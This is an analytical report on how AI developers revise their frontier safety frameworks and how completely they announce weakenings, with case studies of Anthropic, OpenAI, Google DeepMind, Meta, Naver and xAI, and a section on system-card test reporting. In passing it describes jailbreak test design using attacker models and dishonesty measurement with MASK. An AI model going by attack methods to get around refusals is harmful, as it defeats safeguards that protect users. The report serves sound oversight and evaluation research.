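Zhu found 6 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 11 additions in Google DeepMind's 2026 revision, one of only three revisions in which weakenings were not the majority. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI research group independently reviewed the same revision and called it "a meaningful improvement". The post lists six changes, including earlier thresholds for some risks and stricter security, and describes none of them as a weakening. The six weakenings that Zhu counted may have been too minor to mention in a short review,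 or an informed reader may have missed them.

### What a reader of the accounts would believe

Suppose someone reads all eight accounts, believes them, and never opens a framework. This reader learns the direction of 140 changes out of 392.

| | All material changes | Changes the companies announced |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 (48%) | 57 (41%) |
| Strengthened | 54 (14%) | 26 (19%) |
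| Added | 151 (39%) | 57 (41%) |
| Total | 392 | 140 |

A reader who took the announced changes as a fair sample would think that 41% of all changes were weakenings, when the true share is 48%. Among changes to existing commitments only, the reader would think 69% were weakenings, when the true share is 78%. The accounts somewhat understate the share of weakenings in both cases, but the reader would still get the general picture about right.

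The same reader would badly underestimate how much had changed, knowing of 57 weakenings and missing 130. Most of that gap arises because companies leave most changes of either kind unannounced. If they had announced weakenings at the 36% rate for all changes, the reader would have known of 67. At the 48% rate for strengthenings, the reader would have known of 90. The tilt towards good news therefore explains 10 to 33 of the 130 missing weakenings, depending on the comparison. The other 97 to 120 would have gone unannounced even if companies had treated good and bad news alike.

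Which loss matters more depends on what the reader wants to know. The accounts are a tolerable guide for a journalist asking whether a framework is getting stricter or looser. They are little help to an auditor checking whether a company still has to meet a particular requirement, because a given weakening has only a 30% chance of being announced in them.

The skeptical reader in the earlier models could correct for some of this. If they knew that accounts usually include about a third of the changes, they could assume roughly two unannounced changes for each announced one, but they still couldn't tell which commitments had changed.

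### Whether bad news goes missing more often

The most direct evidence is the gap mentioned earlier. Companies left 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) at least partly unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu expresses this as an odds ratio of 2.12, which is the odds for weakenings (130 to 57) divided by the odds for strengthenings (28 to 26). By a standard test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

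That test assumes that the changes are independent of each other, and they aren't. The 56 weakenings in Anthropic's February 2026 revision all came from one rewrite with one announcement. If whoever wrote the announcement preferred to describe broad themes, many of the weakenings would have gone unmentioned together. The evidence is therefore closer to eight observations than to 241.

In seven of the eight revisions, weakenings were less likely to be fully announced than strengthenings. The exception is Anthropic's 2024 revision, in which the company was more forthcoming about weakenings. If the direction of a change made no difference, and each revision is treated as one observation, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would happen about 7% of the time. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard.

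Even the count of seven is uncertain, because some revisions strengthened few existing commitments. OpenAI strengthened only two, and Microsoft, Naver and Anthropic (in 2026) strengthened four each. In each of these four revisions, reclassifying one strengthening from announced to partially announced would reverse the result.

The gap also comes largely from Google DeepMind, which left all 23 of its weakenings at least partly unannounced over two revisions, but only 6 of its 17 strengthenings. In the other six revisions, 107 of 164 weakenings (65%) and 22 of 37 strengthenings (59%) were at least partly unannounced, a gap of 6 points compared with 18 across all eight revisions.

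Some accounts of revisions are more complete than others, so a fairer comparison multiplies the number of weakenings in each revision by the share of all its changes to existing commitments that went unannounced. This gives the number of unannounced weakenings to expect if weakening a commitment didn't affect whether a change was announced. For Google DeepMind, the expected number is about 18 and the actual number was 23. For the other six revisions combined, the expected number is about 107 and the actual number was 107. They match partly because Anthropic's 2024 revision offsets a slight lean the other way in the remaining five.

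So there is good evidence that Google DeepMind's two accounts favored improvements, but little evidence in these counts that the other five companies' accounts did. This difference doesn't show in an average over the eight revisions.

On the lenient reading, which counts a partial announcement as an announcement, the gap nearly vanishes across all companies. Companies were completely silent about 61 of 187 weakenings (33%) and 16 of 54 strengthenings (30%). The odds ratio falls to 1.15, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. But companies announced 37% of weakenings only partially, hinting at the change without saying what had happened, compared with 22% of strengthenings.

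The asymmetry lies mainly in vague language. Companies mentioned that they had "adjusted" or "sharpened" some class of commitments, but left out the direction of the change or implied the wrong one. If they were simply leaving bad news out, weakenings should have gone completely unmentioned more often. Readers can find many of the weakenings if they open the document when they see such words instead of taking them at face value.

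Additions weaken the case further, because companies did not fully announce 94 of 151 (62%). New commitments are usually good news, so if companies like to show off their safety measures, as suggested earlier, they should have announced these eagerly. When additions and strengthenings are combined as good news, the share not fully announced is 60%, compared with 70% for weakenings. Meta's 2026 revision accounts for 57 of the additions, more than a third, and few changelogs would list that many one by one. Naver's count may be too high, because the only public version of its first framework is an English summary page, which could have left out commitments that were in the original.

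### Prose, lists and redlines

Lists of changes were slightly more complete than announcements written as continuous prose, as one might expect. The strict rate was 61% for the five revisions with lists and 70% for the three with prose. To check whether the gap could be a coincidence, Zhu considered all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as prose. About one in eight gave a gap as large as the real one, so the form of the account may make no difference. On the lenient reading, the rates were 29% for lists and 32% for prose.

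Longer announcements weren't much more complete either. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words, the longest of the eight, and left 67% of the changes not fully announced. In it, Anthropic explained the dropped pause commitment at length but didn't mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's list for its 2026 revision was 358 words long and had the lowest strict rate of all.

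Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account. Revisions whose accounts had more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship). The paper's examples are Microsoft, with six items and a strict rate of 86%, and OpenAI, with twelve items and a strict rate of 57%.

The illustration isn't very convincing. OpenAI made 42 material changes and Microsoft 21, so both published two items for every seven changes. Dividing the number of items by the number of changes shrinks the correlation across the eight revisions to −0.13. Google DeepMind's 2026 list had six items, like Microsoft's, and its rate was 48%. With only eight revisions, even −0.58 is too weak to rule out chance, because the usual threshold is about −0.74. It seems plausible that a company discloses more when it lists changes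 individually, but these data are a weak test of it, because no company with a list came close to one item per change.

Anthropic's redlines are the closest thing to a complete record. To see what a redline adds, Zhu traced in full the revision of Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. It contained 61 commitments and only five material changes, four of them weakenings and one an addition. The redline marked all five. A reader who had only the changelog inside the document and the entry on Anthropic's version-history page would have missed one change and learned of another without being told whether it strengthened or weakened the policy.

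Zhu scores the redline at zero on both rates because it shows every change. This is more generous than the test for other accounts, which must also state each change's direction. Anthropic didn't state the direction of two of the five changes in anything it published. Under the ordinary test, those two would count as partially announced, and the strict rate would be 40%. That would still be the lowest rate of any revision, though five changes are too few for much of a comparison. A redline puts the old and new wording side by side, so a patient reader can usually work out a change's direction.

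Readers need patience with a redline because it doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones. In this small revision, six of the fifteen marked passages were editorial, such as the version number and the date. Anthropic published no redline for its February 2026 revision, which made 86 material changes. A redline would probably have marked most of the document, and readers most need a list of the important changes when a rewrite is that large.

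### Who did the coding

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass through all 710 rows, following a written codebook. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually, including every material change the model had coded with low confidence, and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction.

As a test, the same model coded all 710 rows three more times without seeing the earlier codes. The three runs largely matched each other but matched Zhu's codes less closely, mainly because they used "partially announced" far more often. Zhu reviewed all 249 rows on which any run disagreed, had fresh copies of the model code those rows again, and settled the remaining disagreements. These steps changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from silent to partially announced.

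The corrections lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate changed little because it counts silent and partially announced changes together, so moving a change from one category to the other doesn't affect it. The lenient rate deserves some caution because it fell by almost half when its author rechecked it, even if the recheck was an improvement.

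Zhu then had two other Claude models code a sample of fifty rows. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partially announced or silent, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

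Nearly all of those disagreements were between announced and partially announced. The asymmetry between weakenings and strengthenings depends on the same distinction, so coders slightly more willing to count phrases such as "adjusting the update cadence" as announcements could shrink the gap, and stricter ones could widen it. The overall strict rate is less sensitive. In the sample, it was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. The asymmetry also appeared both before and after the earlier corrections. Before them, 75% of weakenings and 50% of strengthenings were coded as unannounced.

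Agreement between models from one family is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may interpret text in similar ways. The models also used a codebook written by the person whose hypothesis it was meant to test, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. Nothing in the results suggests bias toward Anthropic, but a few human coders or another company's models would settle that question much better than another run of Claude.

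### How much depends on the unit of counting

A single changelog line, such as "we made the security requirements less prescriptive", may cover changes to ten separate commitments. If the line is too vague to count as an announcement of any of them, all ten count as unannounced. Splitting commitments more finely therefore tends to raise the rate of unannounced changes, even though the company published the same text.

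To see how much this matters, Zhu grouped the 392 changes into 170 sections of the frameworks. If a section counts as announced when the company announced at least one change in it, the strict rate drops from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. If a section instead counts as unannounced when more than half of its changes are unannounced, the strict rate is 58%. The first rule strongly favors the companies, since one announced improvement makes a whole section count as announced even if it also contains several unannounced weakenings. Even under that rule, companies clearly announced none of the changes in about half of the sections that changed materially.

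These figures don't show whether AI companies are unusually uninformative, because nobody has calculated the same rate for bank policies, drug labels or any other kind of standard. The nearest precedent Zhu cites, a study of more than a million archived privacy policies, did not compare the changes with the companies' own accounts of them. Companies of all kinds may leave most of the detail out of the changelogs they write. If so, the 64% would still be a problem for anyone relying on a safety framework, but we could conclude little from it about AI companies in particular.

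The study is a few months old, and nobody appears to have replicated it or published a detailed reply. Zhu has released the codes, every version of the frameworks, and the fifty-row sample with its instructions, so anyone could do the missing human check by reading fifty pairs of passages.

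## What changed in the safety frameworks, and what the companies said

Counting changes can't show whether companies left out the important ones. To judge that, readers need the old wording, the new wording and the company's own description of the revision. The table below shows all three for nine changes, using passages that Zhu quotes from the frameworks and the companies' accounts.

| Revision | Before | After | Company's account |
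|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause scaling or delay deployment if safeguards fall behind | Act promptly to reduce interim risk until safeguards are ready | No mention |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training until security is adequate | Delay only while holding a significant lead over competitors | Explained at length |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Risk Reports every three to six months | New schedule given, old trigger not mentioned |
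| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable external research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No mention |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision about competitors | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly risky system without them | Listed in the changelog |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates | Definitions "sharpened" |
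| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Both phrases quoted in the changelog |
| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below one in two on a named test | Qualitative criteria for acceptable risk | No account |
| Naver, July 2026 | Quarterly evaluation, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Assessment before launch and evaluation afterwards | Performance criterion "replaced" |

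Companies were fairly open about the changes most likely to be controversial, such as the end of Anthropic's unilateral pause and OpenAI's clause about rivals. The changes they left out or blurred were mostly more technical, such as changes to what triggers a test or who carries it out. The main exception, in the first row of the table, is that Anthropic loosened its best-known promise without mentioning it in its changelog.

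### Anthropic's pause commitment before 2026

Anthropic's early frameworks sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required each model to have the protections that matched how dangerous its capabilities were. In version 1.0, from September 2023, the company wrote that following this scheme implied a commitment to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to meet the safety procedures.

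In version 2.0, a year later, Anthropic instead said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 protections that the company couldn't provide immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures that were faster or simpler to implement but gave the same level of assurance.

Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision and coded it as a silent weakening. The company's announcement, reposted as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced" but said Anthropic was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

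Anthropic had a case for saying so. According to GovAI, the main elements of the first policy carried over into versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. Under that version, if a model in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, matched or exceeded one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause its training until that security was in place.

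Anthropic kept a pause in 2024 but added temporary measures that would come first. Whether this weakened the commitment in practice depends on whether those measures gave the same assurance, which Anthropic's own executives would decide. Zhu's coding seems right to me based on the text, but a little harsh as a headline example. Someone who read the announcement would have known that the policy had become more flexible, though not that the flexibility extended to the pause.

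Anthropic was clearer about its two small revisions in 2025. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Readers might disagree, since an obvious way to steal a model is through employees with access, but the company stated both the old and new scope. It also published a redline for the first time.

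### Version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite kept one commitment to delay. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it is much weaker than the old rule, which applied regardless of what competitors did.

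Anthropic moved its more demanding proposals into industry-wide recommendations, which open its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's announcement post described the rewrite as a move towards "more realistic unilateral commitments". Because of that explanation, Zhu counts several removals as announced, including that of a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances. The post doesn't mention deleting weights, and Zhu first coded this removal as only partially announced. Zhu then decided that the post covered it by announcing the end of hard unilateral commitments as a class. Other readers could reasonably have kept the first coding.

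The post was much less informative about testing. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to comprehensively assess a model when it became notably more capable on risk-related tests, which the company defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods also triggered an assessment.

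In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced these triggers with Risk Reports every three to six months. The post included the new schedule but not the removal of the compute trigger. A fixed schedule is easier for outsiders to check than effective compute, which they can't see. But it doesn't adjust for how fast models are improving, so when progress is rapid, a model could improve more than fourfold between reports.

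Anthropic also removed its plans for security audits from the policy. In the old text, the company promised independent validation of its threat modeling and tests by well-known outside experts. Zhu found a similar but looser statement in Anthropic's separate compliance framework, where the company says its security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed. The announcement did not refer readers to that framework.

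The entry for version 3.0 on the policy page, where Anthropic logs its revisions, is far shorter. In it, Anthropic calls the new version "a comprehensive rewrite", links to the reasoning, and describes two additions, the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of detailed goals. The entry doesn't mention the pause, so the company explained its biggest rollback at length in one place but left it out of the log that readers would normally use to trace changes. There was no redline for this version either, so anyone who wanted the full list of changes had to compare the two policies themselves.

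### The dispute over dropping the pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

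Besides competition, this argument assumes that a paused company would lose much of its influence and that a company that keeps going doesn't push its rivals to go faster. It also raises the question of why Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when it already had competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the rewrite and wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, answers that the original design was a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy if he had held his current view about later changes. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that changes are bad or fine. He also worries that people around these policies have become afraid to admit mistakes.

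If critics accuse companies of betrayal every time they openly weaken a safety framework, but don't comment when a company announces such a change vaguely, companies have a reason to be vague. Critics could remedy this by treating unannounced changes more harshly than announced ones, but someone would have to find the unannounced changes first.

Some critics object to the broken promise as well as to the new policy, so judging a revision on its merits doesn't fully answer them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic went back on many of its earlier promises, including one to hold off when proceeding would be dangerous. In a second post, he adds that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. A promise to pause is useful to them mainly because it holds even if the company later prefers to continue. If the company can drop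 it whenever its judgment changes, they learn only what the company currently intends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, reacted more dismissively. In a comment quoted under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest confidence in the policy. The commenter who quoted him asked where he had previously called the policy empty.

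There was also some doubt about what the original promise was. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader conceded that an earlier description of such commitments hadn't explicitly promised a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read "if needed, we will delay" as having an unstated exception for when other companies weren't delaying. I agree, because a company that wants such an exception can write it down, as Anthropic did in version 3.0.

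The argument about the policy took place because Anthropic had plainly stated what it was giving up. People can't argue in the same way about the removal of a trigger if they haven't noticed that it's gone.

### Anthropic's later revisions

Anthropic has published a redline for every revision since version 3.0, but its written summaries of the changes have been less reliable. When it released version 3.1 in April 2026, Anthropic said it had made "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced the same revision and found four changes that weakened the policy and one addition.

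One of the two updates concerned a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic explained that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The clarification is useful, but Anthropic would probably have reached the threshold sooner under the reading it ruled out. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive well before progress doubled.

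Anthropic changed the comparison it uses to decide when a Risk Report must cover an internal model, and readers could find this change only in the redline. It also changed how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Anthropic mentioned this second change in the changelog but did not say whether it strengthened or weakened the framework.

Version 3.2 strengthened the policy, and Anthropic announced the change clearly. The company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The announcement of version 3.3 was vaguer. Anthropic said that the new version "revises" a threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and "refines" its approach to updates between reports. Readers had to check the redline to find out whether these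 changes made the policy stricter or looser.

Anthropic has added two other records that make changes easier to follow. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, with separate headings for both thresholds, for redactions and for review procedures. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined, by January 2027. It reported completing the goal in October. Readers can check the result against the original goal, and the archive would also show if the company had softened a goal.

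### A threshold in a prospectus and a delay in an essay

Anthropic reported two important developments in November 2026 and gave them very different prominence. On November 10, the company said in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

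Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, checked the company's newsroom and policy page two days later and found no separate announcement. The amendment also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. In the original filing, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. A week after that filing, in an amendment that preceded this one, it added that this had already occurred.

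There are innocent reasons for the lack of an announcement. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied, and in the system card it published the day before the filing, it had promised more information about acceleration soon. A company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to keep its prospectus current. Still, people who followed the safety policy through Anthropic's policy page would have missed one of the most important findings the company had made under it.

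The other, highly visible development came on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that includes a list of voluntary actions by the company. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 technical employees to work that included alignment. Amodei said the delay wasn't a response to any specific incident. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Pausing release is different from delaying pretraining, since a company can train a model without releasing it.

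Nine months after dropping its unilateral commitment to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway, though it alone decided when and for how long.

Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 but did not issue a new version of the policy. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, remained current.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on competitors and outside testing

OpenAI listed a controversial change in the changelog for its April 2025 revision but left out less noticeable ones. The eleventh of the twelve items covers a new provision under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and without comparable safeguards. A reader of the changelog would know that OpenAI had given itself a way to lower its standards.

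None of the twelve items mentions that outside testers lost a standing commitment, either. In the earlier version, OpenAI said it would continue to enable "external research and government access" for model releases, to make testing deeper. A clause in the new version leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion.

The footnote on derived models, also missing from the changelog, is easier to defend. Smaller models made by distilling or compressing a larger one are usually less capable, so OpenAI could reasonably skip extra safeguards when the original was below the "High" threshold. But the footnote also covers fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning can teach a model new skills in a dangerous subject. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions but leaves OpenAI to identify them.

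In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a similar provision about competitors in version 3.0 of its framework. When deciding whether to deploy a model, the company can consider the model's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind didn't clearly tell readers about the provision in its announcement.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can argue that its own model adds little danger and release it with weaker protections than it had planned, which gives a third the same argument. Each decision might be reasonable on its own. Because each company's decision depends on what the others do, it is especially important that companies say plainly when they adopt a clause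 that allows this.

Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research and also narrowed when the threshold applies. In version 2.0, it applied to a model that "can or has been used" to bring about the acceleration. In version 3.0, it applies only to one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new wording lets the company wait to act until a model has sped up research that much, even if the model was already able to. Anthropic's version of the threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, which allowed it to declare the threshold met in November 2026 based on forecasts.

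Google DeepMind made other similar edits in version 3.0. The old text said that red-teaming (testers attacking a system to find its weaknesses) would lead to updates of the safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough). Under the new text, the company may update the safety case if it considers this necessary. It also cut a list of sources it would use to monitor models after release, leaving only the general phrase "post-market monitoring".

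None of these edits proves that Google DeepMind became less careful. A figure such as "2x" may give a false sense of precision if nobody can measure AI progress well enough to apply it, but the company didn't make that argument in its announcement.

Zhu notes that Stelling and colleagues had already listed the missing figure among the changes that weakened the framework. They conclude that frameworks may currently work better for helping companies develop their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold companies to account. I find this persuasive for Google DeepMind's 2025 revision. One would expect an internal working document to drop committee names and rephrase thresholds, because colleagues already know what has changed. These edits cause trouble when regulators and researchers treat the document as a fixed promise.

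Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, was better in both content and disclosure. Most of the changes were improvements, and the company included a list of changes in the framework itself. It clearly announced none of the six weakenings, but it left only three changes of any kind unmentioned, so the list touched on at least three of the weakenings. This pattern would be expected from a company that likes to report progress, but this revision also contained many more improvements to report.

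### Meta and Naver

Meta gave the clearest notice of a weakened commitment in any of these revisions. Under its 2025 framework, a model was high risk if it gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, and Meta would not release it externally. In the April 2026 version, Meta changed the measure for such models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and quoted both phrases in the changelog.

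The changelog may make the change look worse than it was. The old rule already required the company to use mitigations to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, so it did not prohibit releasing the model after more work. The new version also requires strong additional evidence that the mitigations can withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu codes the change as a weakening but marks it as mixed because part of the commitment became stricter.

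Meta put the changelog on page 44 of the new framework and left out many of the revision's other changes. But the changelog describes the most important weakening clearly enough that readers would be unlikely to mistake it for an improvement.

Naver's case is less clear-cut. In its 2024 framework, the company aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. In July 2026, Naver replaced this with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. It said in its press release that it was giving up "a single performance-based criterion" and would consider context, use case and impact separately.

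Zhu treats that sentence as a full announcement of a weakening, which seems generous to Naver. Several criteria sound better than one, and the sentence doesn't mention the quarterly schedule. Naver's description would probably count as partial by the standard Zhu applied to Microsoft's phrase about "adjusting" its reviews.

### xAI's four revisions without an account

xAI did not explain the four revisions it made in February, August and December 2025 and June 2026. The February revision came ten days after the original draft and contained one material change. The August 2025 revision contained 34, and the June 2026 revision contained 44.

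Some of the rollbacks were substantial. In August 2025, xAI weakened its commitment to have external red teams test its safeguards. In June 2026, it removed its requirement that a model have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before deployment. MASK tests whether models make statements that contradict what they appear to believe. In place of that requirement, xAI says it applies criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

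The old condition was easy to meet, since a model failed only if it was dishonest at least half the time. The new text could lead to stricter decisions, because it covers every risk the company identifies and includes a margin of safety. But outsiders with access to the model could run MASK to check whether xAI had met the old condition, and they can't check the new criteria this way because those have no numerical threshold.

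xAI's silence doesn't look like an attempt to promote good news over bad. Across the four revisions, the company weakened, removed or relocated 43 commitments, strengthened 23 and added 22. It announced none of the 45 improvements either. The lack of any account still favors the company in one respect, because readers who assume that a framework stays much the same will overlook the weakenings, but it costs xAI the credit for its improvements too.

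Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions to their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind needed to give a fuller account of what it had changed, and xAI, which had published no account, needed to publish one.

### Files that changed under the same version number

Readers can at least tell that a framework has changed if the company gives it a new version number. In early 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework without changing the number. By March 28, less than two months after the original release, the file contained two material edits and several minor ones.

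Meta narrowed its framework to cover only models that exceed the existing frontier. A new Meta model that merely equaled the best available models would no longer be covered, even though it could be just as dangerous.

The other material edit is harder to interpret. In the trigger for its rule against release, Meta replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario", which is a particular way someone might cause such an outcome. The new wording could make the rule stricter, if helping with one scenario is easier to establish than helping to cause a catastrophe. It could also make the rule looser, if a model's help falls outside the scenarios Meta has thought of.

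Meta also changed "i.e." to "e.g." in part of a definition, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu doesn't count this as material. Readers are unlikely to notice such a small edit without comparing the files by computer, even though it changes the sentence's meaning.

Because Meta reused the label, two people can both cite version 1.1 and mean different texts. A researcher who downloaded the file in February would score Meta on a commitment the company had since narrowed, and neither the researcher nor a reader checking the work would have reason to suspect the change.

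Most of the other eight replacements were harmless. OpenAI corrected punctuation, and Microsoft fixed broken text. Magic, a startup that builds AI for writing software, replaced the test scores it had used to justify a trigger for further safety work, but kept the trigger. Within two days of publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed AISI, a government AI institute, from a list of organizations that had helped identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu doesn't treat that edit as material either, though it would interest readers who had been reassured by the institute's involvement.

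Google DeepMind replaced one of its files to correct a link and added a page recording the correction and its date. Meta published no record of either of its material edits.

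## How system cards report worse results and admitted gaps

Readers can compare two versions of a safety framework line by line, but with test results they depend much more on the developer, which chooses which tests to run, which older models to show next to the new one, and what to put in the summary. As a result, readers can miss a safety regression from one system card to the next even if every number in both is correct.

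### How a decline gets lost

Companies sometimes release a model before its system card. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before answering. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini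 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

That is plausible but circumstantial. A mode that uses more computation on each question can score much higher without a new model. But this doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an increase in performance triggers the framework, whatever the cause. Google may well have run good tests, but readers had no new results that week to compare with the old ones.

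Developers also redesign their tests, usually for decent reasons. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to the model's system card, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances to its standard tests of harmful requests, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two tests on child sexual abuse. Each change makes sense, but readers can no longer follow the old category that combined self-harm and disordered eating from one model to the next.

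The same appendix, which starts on page 218, includes a worse result. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, 1.4 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 4.6. Its failure rate was therefore about 2.2%, nearly three times Opus 4.6's rate of about 0.8%. Anthropic had a fair reason to give this result little prominence, because it wasn't offering the model to the public, who send most of the requests these tests imitate.

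A developer that changes its tests can keep results comparable by running an older model on the new versions. OpenAI did this after updating some of its alignment tests in September 2026, and added GPT-6 Astra's new results to an appendix of the card it had already published. Readers can therefore compare Astra with later models that are tested only on the new versions. Retesting an older model takes some computing time, and it works only while the developer can still run it.

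The comparison model can also change. OpenAI warns in the same card that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. If OpenAI has improved the older model since launch, the new model has to score higher to show a gain. If the older model has gotten worse, a lower score is enough, and the older model's decline never appears as a regression.

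Tests that developers build from an older model's mistakes can make a newer model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose two models each respond badly to 5% of requests, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer collects 100 requests that the old model got wrong and runs both models on them. The old model scores 0 and the new one about 95, although they are equally safe. If the new model responded badly twice as often, it would still score about 90.

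Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but OpenAI acknowledges a version of it. For one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI instructed attacker models to break earlier GPT models. It says it therefore expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data. This guards against Astra having trained on similar prompts, but the test prompts still targeted its predecessors. OpenAI's second jailbreak test is fairer because the attacker adapts over several turns to whichever model it is facing. Astra also beat earlier models on that test, so the improvement is probably real, even if the first test exaggerates it.

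Broad labels can hide a change that a score would show. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5's alignment risk (the risk from misaligned behavior) as very low, but added that it was higher than for previous Sonnet models.

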